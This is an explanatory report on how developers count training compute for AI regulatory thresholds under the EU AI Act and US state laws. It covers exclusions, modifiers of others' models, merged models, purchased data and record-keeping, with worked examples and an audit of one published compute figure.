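Recomputation is the easiest exclusion to defend. The Forum excludes it because the repeated operations only save memory and add nothing to the model's capability. If two companies train identical models on identical data, and only one has enough memory to avoid recomputation, counting the recomputed operations would give them different totals. In the invented project, the pre-training figure would be 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the company that avoids recomputation and 10 × 10^24 for the other.

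Casper and colleagues call this exclusion a loophole. They argue that some operations aren't needed in theory but chips perform them anyway, and they give the example of multiplying by zero. This happens when a developer uses dropout, a technique that randomly sets some of the numbers in a network to zero during training. But dropout can improve a model, whereas recomputation reproduces numbers that the chips have already calculated. It's hard to see how a company could hide useful training there. (The 6ND rule includes the multiplications by zero in any case.)

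The stricter rule does have one practical advantage, in that a regulator with records of everything the chips executed could check the total without having to find out which layers the software recomputed.

### Discarded branches

Casper and colleagues have a stronger case on discarded branches. The Forum leaves these out because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. That is true of a branch that failed, but when developers train several versions and keep the one that tests best, the rejected versions help to produce a better model.

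The European Commission accepts this reasoning for synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to select those ten. If the company in the invented project kept a tenth of its synthetic data, counting only that tenth would lower the total from 1.02 × 10^25 to 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

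The same argument applies to a company that trains ten versions of a model and keeps one. The Commission's exclusion covers exploratory research and failed experiments, from which only people learn. A version discarded after a planned comparison seems closer to a rejected sample. If the company in the example trained its discarded branch as a rival candidate for release, then under a cautious reading of the Commission's general rule it would add the 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP.

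Counting every experiment would change what the figure measures. Denain and Wu found that final training runs account for a minority of companies' research and development compute spending. An experiment may also contribute to no later model, or to several, with no obvious way to divide its compute among them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in basic research and would rely on developers to explain in a report which work they had assigned to which model.

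### Synthetic data and teachers

The Commission counts a teacher model's forward passes when they generate private data for the student, but not the operations that trained the teacher. In the hypothetical project, the total therefore includes 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP for generating the data and excludes 20 × 10^24 FLOP for training the teacher.

The Commission gives no reason for leaving out the teacher's training, but one good reason is that a company can use the same teacher for many students. If it made ten small models this way, counting the teacher each time would add 2 × 10^26 FLOP to its reported totals, ten times what training the teacher took. Every student would also exceed the EU's threshold, even one trained with only 10^22 FLOP.

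However, distillation can transfer much of a teacher's ability to a student with little compute, so the student's own total may be a poor guide to what it can do. DeepSeek, for example, reported that DeepSeek-V3 cost less than $6 million to develop. Casper and colleagues call this figure misleadingly low because it leaves out the training of R1, the reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3.

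The example is weaker than it looks because R1 was trained from V3's own base model, so V3's total already included most of the teacher's compute. Adding Epoch AI's estimate for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, the first model in that series, would raise the total from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so the omission is modest. DeepSeek had also stated that its cost figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The invented project illustrates the problem better, because its teacher took two and a half times as much compute as the student's pre-training.

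A teacher that large would itself exceed the EU's threshold, so the company would have to notify the Commission if it put the teacher on the EU market. It might have to do so even if it kept the teacher in-house. According to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary from an Italian university, the Commission may treat a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product it sells. It is debatable whether writing training data for another model counts as such a process.

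The Commission leaves out the compute used to generate public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data. Casper and colleagues give two more reasons to exempt free resources: it's often impossible to find out how much compute went into them, and they give everyone the same starting point.

The Commission's reason for the exemption and the difficulty of tracing the compute don't apply to data that a developer generated and published itself, but the exemption covers any publicly accessible synthetic data. Read literally, it would allow the company in the example to publish its dataset, leave out 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP and report 9.2 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example in the previous six months. A developer that relied on the literal reading would also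 have to reconcile it with the Commission's general rule to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

### Reward models, evaluations and safety work

The Commission leaves out the compute used to train reward models and other auxiliary models, again without giving a reason. In the example, this is only 0.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The exemption covers only training, not running the reward model. Because every rollout the reward model scores helps determine how the parameters change, it is safer to count the scoring as part of reinforcement learning.

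Evaluations are exempt from the total if they are "purely diagnostic", which depends on how the developer uses the results. Testing the finished model for a published report is diagnostic. If the developer uses the results to choose the next training problems, the test helps improve the model, so it should count under the general rule. Developers who use the hardware method also have to subtract the hours spent on exempt tests.

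Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the rules don't discourage it. This work includes filtering images of child sexual abuse out of training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. The Commission also exempts safety tests, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But it counts training a model to refuse requests, because that changes the model's parameters.

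The difference is usually small, but it could matter to the company in the example. If the company used 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP of its reinforcement learning to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, exempting that work would lower the Commission's total from 10.2 to 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The company would then have a motive to label ordinary training as safety training. Casper and colleagues would require a detailed justification that an auditor could check, but it's often hard to show that training made a model safer without also making it more useful.

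Their broader remedy is an itemised report that lists each activity and explains every estimate and exemption. This would help even if the rules remained unsettled, because a regulator who thought the discarded branch should count could add its 1.5 × 10^24 operations to the total without asking the company to recalculate. The Commission already requires a notification to describe how the developer estimated the figure, including any approximations, but its guidelines don't ask for a separate figure for each activity.

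Casper and colleagues also want a separate threshold for cost. Human-written data is expensive but takes no compute to produce, while machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot. A company that switched between them to get below one threshold would move closer to the other. A cost threshold would also help when a developer buys answers from another company's model, since the developer would know the price but might not know how many operations the answers took.

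### When counting starts and stops

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with its large pre-training run, which may follow smaller experimental runs. It treats all later work by the same company as development of the same model, even after release. Developers should estimate the cumulative compute before the large run starts and, if the estimate is below the threshold, keep monitoring the total for the rest of the lifecycle.

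This is hard to reconcile with recital 111, which refers to activities "prior to deployment". Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and later improves it with another 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is then 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission's instructions imply that the company must notify the Commission. The company could argue that the recital excludes training after release, but if counting stopped at release, companies could avoid notification by releasing a model early and finishing its training afterwards.

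The Forum is more concerned about the number of reports. Developers often make several versions from one base model, and assessing each would be expensive and add little information, so the Forum recommends that a developer report only the best version from each base model in a fixed period, such as six months. The count for any one version stays the same, but the developer gets some control over which total it reports, since the Forum would accept the developer's judgement of which version is best.

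### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers much less detail. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model.

This wording makes clear that reinforcement learning counts. It does not specify whether to include compute used for synthetic data, discarded branches, recomputation, teacher models, reward models or evaluations. The statute also does not define a "material" modification or set a margin of error.

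If every figure in the invented project were ten times larger, the original run and reinforcement learning would come to 9.2 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold. Adding synthetic data would raise the total to 1.02 × 10^26, above the threshold. A developer could argue for leaving it out because the data is generated before training and isn't on the law's list, but the law requires the total to "include" the listed items, which doesn't necessarily rule out others. Recomputation would also take the model over the threshold, at 1.12 × 10^26. Some in industry would leave it out, but a literal reader could count it because the chips perform those operations during the training run.

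New York's legislature at first chose a different way to deal with distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. This rule would have covered the student because of its teacher, without adding the teacher's operations to the student's total. That approach avoids counting the same training toward many models' totals, but it requires a definition of distillation.

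Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so developers shouldn't rely on the earlier wording. Developers in Illinois have to start from the definition in that state's own statute. The Commission's list of exclusions has no legal force in any of the three states.

### Have the EU rules changed?

The Commission published its guidelines in July 2025 and formally adopted them that November. BioDiritto's account of the adopted version gives the same thresholds, two estimation methods and 6ND formula. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

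The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are dated 18 July 2025 on their download page. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, which could suggest that there is a newer set, but the rules it describes are the 2025 ones.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the part about training compute. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every change in the text, and Article 51(2) still refers to the cumulative amount of computation and a threshold of 10^25. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, gives the Commission several new powers to adjust the rules, but none of them are about training compute.

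The Commission can already change the threshold under Article 51(3) and, under Article 53(5), set detailed methods for the measurements in a model's technical documentation. Setting such methods could make parts of the current guidance binding.

So far the debate has been about the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold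 a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold in the Act was still unchanged at the end of July 2026.

A higher threshold would exempt some developers from the systemic-risk rules, but it wouldn't settle which operations to count. If the threshold were 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, for example, the company in the invented project would be well below it by the Commission's count but above it if every operation counted.

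The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has had the power to demand information and impose fines since 2 August 2026. The Commission says the office prefers to check compliance and clarify questions through technical discussions with developers. A company with a total as close to the threshold as 1.02 × 10^25 could use those discussions to ask about its discarded branch or its published dataset before it settles on a figure.

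## What must a developer count when the model was first trained by others?

A developer that builds on someone else's model needs two totals. The first includes only the developer's own training and shows how much it changed the model. The second includes all the training behind the finished model, including the training that produced the original weights. If a company uses 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP to improve a model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the first total is 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the second is 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under EU rules, the first total helps determine whether the company becomes legally responsible for the model, and the second helps determine whether the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk.

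### The one-third criterion

A downstream modifier is a company that changes a model developed by someone else, without acting on the original developer's behalf. The European Commission gives it the legal duties of a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the Commission compares compute:

modifier's own training compute > original model's training compute ÷ 3

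For an original of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit is about 1.33 × 10^24. With compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, the results are:

| Modifier's own training | Share of original | Becomes a provider? | Finished model | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% | No | 4.4 | No |
| 1.3 | 32.5% | No | 5.3 | No |
| 1.4 | 35% | Yes | 5.4 | No |
| 6.1 | 152.5% | Yes | 10.1 | Yes |

In the last row, the finished model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold even though neither company used 10^25 FLOP. The two tests can also leave nobody clearly obliged to notify the Commission. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the modifier adds 2 × 10^24, the finished model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modifier used less than the 3 × 10^24 that would make it a provider.

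The Commission chose a relative limit because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one. If the modifier trains all the weights, the parameter count cancels out, and the limit is a third of the original number of training tokens. For example, training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier would reach the limit after about 5.6 trillion tokens, or 8.3 trillion if it trained only small adapters, because that takes about four operations per weight per token instead of six.

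A developer who modifies a model without systemic risk counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so generating synthetic data doesn't count toward the limit. It's less clear whether generating rollouts for reinforcement learning does. The cautious choice is to include rollout generation, using eight operations per parameter per token instead of six.

A modifier that becomes a provider is responsible only for its own changes. It has to document them, summarise the data it used and apply a copyright policy to that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and manage the risks. In the notification, the modifier reports the compute used for its own training, because that is the figure that triggered the notification.

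In its FAQ, the European Commission says modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances". But compute is only an indication of whether a change is significant, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission says little about what makes a change significant. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a later FAQ from the AI Office also considers who has operational control of the resulting system. Similarly, under the guidelines, when a company fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's online service, the original developer may be the one modifying the model because it keeps control of the weights.

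### When the original figure is unknown

The Commission sets fallback limits for a modifier that can't be expected to know the original model's compute and can't estimate it either:

| Original model | Limit on the modifier's own training |
|---|---|
| Poses systemic risk | A third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Does not pose systemic risk | A third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

These fallback limits are usually much stricter than the true limit. The fallback is a fortieth of the true limit for the original model of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a tenth for a systemic-risk model trained with 10^26 FLOP. A modifier that can make even a rough estimate of the original model's training compute therefore has good reason to do so, and the Commission refers modifiers to the same two methods that original developers use.

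An error in the estimate of the original model's training compute carries over to the limit. If the original figure of 4 × 10^24 could be wrong by 30 per cent in either direction, the limit is between 0.9 and 1.7 × 10^24. The modifier should also use the same method for both figures. If it calculates the original compute from parameters and tokens but its own from chip-hours, an inaccurate utilisation figure will distort the ratio.

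### The Thomson models

This seems to have happened in the most detailed public example. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026) describes two models that the information company Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work. Thomson Reuters started from open models by the Chinese company Alibaba, turning Qwen3.5-397B into Thomson-1.0-Large and Qwen3.6-35B into Thomson-1.0-Small. It updated all the weights instead of using adapters.

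They first continued pre-training on 200 billion tokens. Next came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and then two stages of reinforcement learning. During both of these stages, another 32 chips ran language models that judged the answers. Chen and colleagues used the Commission's hardware method, with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second for each Nvidia B200 chip. For the large model they report:

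| Stage | Chips | Hours | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 284 | 85% | 2.50 × 10^23 |
| DPO, first stage | 64 | 6.2 | 66% | 2.13 × 10^21 |
| DPO, second stage | 64 | 9.5 | 66% | 3.25 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 208 | 64 | 35% | 3.76 × 10^22 |
| Judging answers, first stage | 32 | 64 | 35% | 5.80 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 224 | 137 | 56% | 1.40 × 10^23 |
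| Judging answers, second stage | 32 | 137 | 56% | 2.00 × 10^22 |
| Total | | | | 4.60 × 10^23 |

The total is based on 87,842 chip-hours. An earlier step that changed the model's values added 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP, which is too little to matter. The small model took 1.63 × 10^23 FLOP.

The chip-hours are exact, but Chen and colleagues measured utilisation only while training the small model and applied the results to both models. During reinforcement learning, utilisation varied by 16.5 percentage points either way in the first stage and 19.3 in the second. A uniform utilisation of 30 per cent, which they call conservative, would give about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the large model. Their own figures give a total 2.2 times as high.

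### What the 85 per cent measured

Chen and colleagues don't say how they measured utilisation. They mention the 6ND formula as a cross-check, and note correctly that N should be the active parameters, but they don't give the result. The base model has 17 billion active parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* (2026), so for the continued pre-training the formula gives:

6 × (17 × 10^9) × (200 × 10^9) ≈ 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP

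The table lists twelve times as much compute. At peak speed, the 128 chips could have performed 2.9 × 10^23 operations in that time, so they achieved about 7 per cent of their peak. To match the table's figure, they would have needed to reach about 85 per cent and process about 2.5 trillion tokens.

Neither attention nor recomputation can explain a gap this large. The sequences were only 8,192 tokens long, and repeating the whole forward pass adds only a third to the compute. Counting all 397 billion parameters doesn't explain it either, because that gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the chips could have performed at full speed.

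The same conclusion follows from the small model, on which Chen and colleagues took their measurements. If it used all 35 billion of its parameters for every token, training on 200 billion tokens would take 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 43 per cent of what its chips could have performed. The true share must be lower, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The 85 per cent therefore can't be the share of peak arithmetic speed that the chips achieved, and is probably the share of time they were busy.

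The 56 per cent for the second stage of reinforcement learning is almost as hard to believe. Chen and colleagues used no reference model, so each rollout token took about eight operations per active parameter, plus attention. Without attention, 1.40 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough for about a trillion rollout tokens. That is five times as many tokens as in the continued pre-training, in less chip time, even though rollouts must be generated one token at a time. Long rollouts need more operations for attention, which would lower the token count, but probably not by enough to make the figure believable. Chen and colleagues partly attribute the lower figure in the first stage to the overhead of computing rewards during training. That overhead would reduce the share of time a chip is busy, which also suggests that they measured busy time.

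If the chips averaged 7 per cent utilisation throughout, the large model's total would be about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a ninth of the published figure. This correction is rough because the logs may show a different rate for each stage. Even the "conservative" 30 per cent would be more than four times too high for the continued pre-training.

### Adding the inherited weights

In paragraph 121 of its guidelines, the European Commission says that a model's cumulative compute includes the compute used to train any existing weights it builds on. The figure to compare with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is therefore the compute used to train Qwen3.5 plus the compute Thomson Reuters used for its own training. Chen and colleagues use the wrong total when they compare their 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP with the threshold and conclude that neither model falls under the rules for systemic risk. They add that this would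 hold even if the chips had run at their peak, which would give 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

The missing input is the number of tokens Alibaba used. The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 signals that China's open-weight AI race is far from slowing down* reports only that it was considerably more than for the previous generation. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, which gives a lower bound for pre-training Qwen3.5:

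6 × (17 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Adding the published 4.6 × 10^23 brings the finished model's total to at least 4.1 × 10^24. Chen and colleagues' conclusion is probably still right, since Alibaba would have had to use about 94 trillion tokens to reach the 10^25 threshold. But their comparison puts the model at less than a twentieth of that threshold, when it is at least two-fifths of the way there.

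Thomson Reuters would also have to count the compute used to generate its private synthetic data, which made up about a third of the 200 billion tokens. Even if a model with 400 billion active parameters had generated all of it, and had processed as many input tokens as it generated, this would add only about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, plus the compute for any discarded samples.

The answer is clearer under the one-third criterion, which doesn't make Thomson Reuters a provider. A third of 3.7 × 10^24 is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company's published figure is about an eighth of the original. It would have stayed below the limit even if its chips had run at peak speed the whole time.

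The result would be different if nobody could estimate Qwen3.5's compute. The fallback limit would then be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, assuming that Qwen3.5 doesn't pose systemic risk. The published total is 14 times that limit, and even the rough corrected figure of 5 × 10^22 FLOP exceeds it.

Utilisation matters more for the small model. Its base model may have about 3 billion active parameters, like Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier Alibaba model of similar size. Pre-training on 36 trillion tokens would then have taken about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the limit would be 2.2 × 10^23. The published figure of 1.63 × 10^23 is below the limit, but the 2.85 × 10^23 that the chips could have performed at their peak is above it. A count based on tokens would remove most of the doubt, because 200 billion tokens is less than 1 per cent of 36 trillion.

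### When the modifier trains more than the original developer

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission expected few modifiers to pass the one-third limit and described the criterion as mainly forward-looking. Less than a year later, Cursor's programming models seemed far above it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. Cursor's own training used about three times the compute of that base, which is about nine times the limit.

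Cursor's *Composer 2.5* states that the next version started from the same Kimi checkpoint. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* also reports that Cursor's share of the compute was 85 per cent, which puts its training at about 17 times the one-third limit. A modifier that knows its share can apply this limit without knowing the FLOP count of either the original training or its own.

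Estimating the finished model's total compute requires an absolute figure for pre-training. If pre-training Kimi K2.5 took at least as much compute as Kimi K2 (3.0 × 10^24 FLOP), the total is at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Composer 2 and at least 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Composer 2.5. Both totals would exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold, although the base model alone might not.

This depends on what Cursor's percentages measure. If they are shares of chip time or cost, they overstate Cursor's share of the operations, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. If Cursor's utilisation was a third of the original developer's, its training of Composer 2 would have taken 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the original training, and the finished model's total would be 6.0 × 10^24. That total is below 10^25, but Cursor's own training would still be three times the one-third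 limit.

Customers may not know that a model was built on another model's weights. Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi only after users found references to Kimi and asked about them. Anyone who trained a new model from Composer 2 without knowing this could easily leave out the compute used to train Kimi.

### Merged models

Developers can also combine the weights of several models, usually by averaging them. Chen and colleagues did this after continued pre-training weakened some of their model's existing skills. They averaged the new weights with those from before that stage, in chosen proportions, and recovered most of what the model had lost.

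Merging takes hardly any compute. A weighted average of two models with 397 billion parameters each requires two multiplications and one addition per parameter, or about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP. But paragraph 121 also covers merged weights, so the finished model's total includes all the compute used to train the models merged into it, whatever their shares of the average. If the new weights count for only 30 per cent, the developer still has to include all the compute that produced them.

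When the merged models share an ancestor, the developer should count the ancestor's training compute only once. Suppose two companies start from the same base model, which took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each adds 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Each version then totals 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A third company that merges them should report (4 + 3.1 + 3.1) × 10^24 = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the two published totals would give 1.42 × 10^25 FLOP, which counts the base model's training twice.

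The merged model is just above the systemic-risk threshold, although the company used almost no compute to make it. The one-third criterion is therefore a poor test for mergers, and it is worded for a single original model. The company would have to assess directly whether it had significantly changed the model's capabilities.

Thomson Reuters could have left out the compute used to train Qwen3.5 if it had trained a new network on Qwen3.5's answers instead of starting from its weights, because the Commission exempts the training of teacher models.

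### Data bought from a closed model

A developer may pay to use another company's model to write training data. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data makes no exception for data from an outside supplier. The bill normally lists how many tokens the developer bought, but the supplier may keep the model's size secret.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier would count the compute behind purchased services and let the developer estimate it from context and the market value of compute. They compare this to how accountants estimate the "fair value" of an asset with no exact price. They suggest that regulators could publish approved methods and margins of error.

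Suppose a developer pays $100,000 for 20 billion tokens. Thomson Reuters' final training run cost less than $450,000, or about $5 per chip-hour. At that price, $100,000 pays for 20,000 hours on a B200, and at 10 per cent utilisation:

(20,000 × 3,600) × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.1 ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

If half the price covers the supplier's profit and other costs, the price-based estimate falls to 8 × 10^21 FLOP. The developer can check this against a guess at the model's size. A model with 30 to 300 billion active parameters would use between 1.2 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP to process 20 billion tokens. The two ranges overlap, but neither is precise, and the price-based estimate would be too low if the supplier sells below cost.

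A precise estimate is often unnecessary. In a project that takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, even the highest of these estimates adds only 0.4 per cent, and the Commission's 30 per cent margin applies to the total, not to each item. The uncertainty matters if bought data makes up a large part of the project or if the total is close to a threshold. In either case, the developer should use the high end of the range or ask the supplier for a figure.

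### Open models and data

Casper and colleagues exempt open resources that a developer gets for free from others, including base models, but not resources it buys. Under their principles, Thomson Reuters could leave out the compute used to train Qwen3.5 and report only its own work, including any data it bought or generated. By the Commission's method, the total for the same model would be at least 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

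Developers can reasonably exempt the compute behind a dataset collected from thousands of websites because it is hard to trace, but that reason is weaker for a well-documented base model, where 6ND gives a usable estimate. The fact that every developer can start from the same free model also reveals little about how capable the finished model is. If the base model's compute were exempt, a company could take an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, add another 9 × 10^24 and still report a total below 10^25.

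Casper and colleagues recognise this problem when the open model has already passed a threshold, because a modest amount of further training can substantially change a very capable model. They cite a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that had a second threshold for such cases, but they leave the choice to regulators. The EU's one-third criterion has a similar purpose, though a third of the original compute is a large amount of further training.

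Without the six-month exception for a developer's own releases, a company could publish a half-finished base model, download it again and leave most of the training out of its count. The rule also defines a developer to include formal partners, so two companies working together couldn't avoid it by having one publish the base model and the other finish it.

A company could still get around the time limit by waiting seven months. The Commission's approach has no such limit. It adds the compute used to train inherited weights, no matter when the original developer released them.

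## Why must the technical team supply the inputs?

A lawyer or manager who has to report training compute without the engineers' records may turn to the model card, the short description that many developers publish with a model. Developers write model cards for people who want to use the model, so the cards leave out much of the information needed for the calculation.

### Who holds each input

The model configuration file specifies the layers, their widths and any experts. The data loader is the software that feeds tokens to the model, and its token counts go into the training log. The job scheduler assigns chips to jobs and records when each job starts and stops. A profiler measures what the chips do during a sample of training steps.

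| Input | Record | Usual keeper | What goes wrong with a model card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Model configuration | Model designers | The headline figure is often the total |
| Tokens processed | Data-loader counts | Training team | The card may give the dataset size, without repeats |
| Sequence lengths in each stage | Data-loader settings | Training team | The card gives the longest context the model accepts |
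| Number of chips and hours | Job-scheduler logs | Infrastructure team | The hours may include other work or omit a stage |
| Number format and peak speed | Training settings and the chip's data sheet | Performance engineers | The reader looks up the chip and finds the speed with sparsity |
| Utilisation | Profiler output and tokens per second | Performance engineers | The card has no figure, so the reader guesses |
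| Tokens generated for rollouts and training data | Generation logs | Post-training team or a contractor | The card rarely mentions them |
| Compute behind a base model | The original developer's records | Another company | The card gives only the base model's name |

In a small company one person may keep all of these, but in a large one no single team can fill in the table. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes an infrastructure team at an American research institute that provides the chips for large training jobs. The team tracks the chips' availability (how often they are healthy and ready for work) and their occupancy (the fraction of available time in which they are occupied). The hardware method needs a different figure, utilisation, which has to come from people who know how many operations the model performs per token.

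Sequence lengths are easy to overlook. Erben and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, with only about 5 per cent of the training on sequences of 131,000 tokens. The 6ND rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. Someone who knew only the maximum context and applied it to the whole run would get an estimate about two-thirds higher than the 6ND figure.

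Even research papers often lack the inputs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the compute behind advances in AI methods, and some of its figures came from personal correspondence with the researchers who did the work. For other advances, the papers didn't contain enough information for an estimate.

### Training in fragments

Few large models are trained in a single uninterrupted run. Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and the state of its training. When a chip fails, they go back to the last checkpoint and repeat the steps since then. Erben and colleagues estimate that hardware fails about once every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

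If a run fails at step 10,400 and restarts from step 10,000, the chips execute 400 steps twice, but only the second set affects the finished model. The European Commission asks developers to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, so it seems reasonable to leave out the lost steps. Engineers then have to check whether their token counter includes them. A counter stored in the checkpoint excludes them because it returns to its earlier value after a restart, but one that adds up every token sent to the chips includes them. Chip-hours also include them unless someone subtracts them.

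The size of this correction varies. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced utilisation by only about 1 per cent during Llama 3's training. Beam's developer lost 23 per cent of its pre-training period to interruptions and other uses of the cluster.

Adding together the token counts of successive checkpoints can count the same tokens twice, because the count in a log is usually cumulative. If three checkpoints have counts of 5, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, the model has processed 10 trillion, not 23 trillion. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens processed since the previous checkpoint.

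Moving training to another cluster or type of chip doesn't change the operation count, since a token requires the same arithmetic on any chip. But the hardware method needs a separate entry for each cluster, with its hours, peak speed and utilisation. This becomes difficult when several jobs share a chip because, as Erben and colleagues point out, engineers can't measure each job's utilisation separately.

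Outside companies may hold some of the records needed for the estimate. The Commission treats work done "on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model's development, so a contractor's compute still counts toward the total. The developer and contractor should agree before the work starts which counts the contractor will hand over, since the contractor may have no reason to keep its logs afterwards. A contractor that wants to keep its methods secret could instead provide a subtotal in FLOP, explain how it calculated the figure, and name the checkpoints it started from and produced.

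### A small ledger

The safest way to combine these fragments is a ledger in which every training stage starts from a named checkpoint and ends at another. Take an invented model with 50 billion active parameters. A partner carried out the last part of pre-training, and a contractor used a larger model, with 100 billion active parameters, to write private training data:

| Stage | Checkpoints | Log held by | New tokens | FLOP per token | Total (10^24 FLOP) |
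|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, first cluster | Start to A | Developer | 18 trillion | 300 billion | 5.40 |
| Pre-training, second cluster | A to B | Partner | 8 trillion | 300 billion | 2.40 |
| Generating data | None | Contractor | 2 trillion | 200 billion | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuning on the best data | B to C | Developer | 0.5 trillion | 300 billion | 0.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | C to D | Developer | 1 trillion | 400 billion | 0.40 |
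| Total | | | | | 8.75 |

The partner's log ends at 26 trillion tokens because its counter continued from checkpoint A. Someone who entered 26 trillion instead of 8 trillion would count the first cluster's work twice and get a total of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Someone with only the developer's and contractor's logs would get 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The checkpoint column helps to catch both mistakes. If no entry connects A to B, a stage is missing. If the second entry runs from the start to B, it overlaps with the first. Generating data has no checkpoints because it doesn't change the model, so someone has to look for such work separately, for example by asking where each training dataset came from. (If the developer had started from another company's model, the compute behind those weights would be the first line.)

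Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report estimates by both methods. Comparing the estimates for each stage is most useful, because errors in different stages can cancel out in the total. Erben and colleagues also suggest using the harmonic mean of the two estimates, an average that falls closer to the lower number, as the final figure. That does little harm when the estimates are close. But for the continued pre-training of Thomson-1.0-Large, the two methods give 2.0 × 10^22 and 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The harmonic mean is 3.7 × 10^22, almost twice the lower estimate, which is the more credible one. When the estimates differ that much, the engineers need to find out which input is wrong.

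### Automatic counters

Training software often produces a FLOP figure by itself, which makes it tempting to copy that number into a report. The Trainer program from Hugging Face, which many developers use for fine-tuning, stores a running total called total_flos. In its standard form, it multiplies six by the number of tokens and the number of parameters, leaving out the input embedding table. This is the 6ND rule, with the same weaknesses:

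- It leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention.
- It counts every expert in a mixture-of-experts model, not just the active ones.
- It counts six operations for a frozen weight, when the usual number is four.
- If the model uses one table for both input and output, it leaves out the output step as well.

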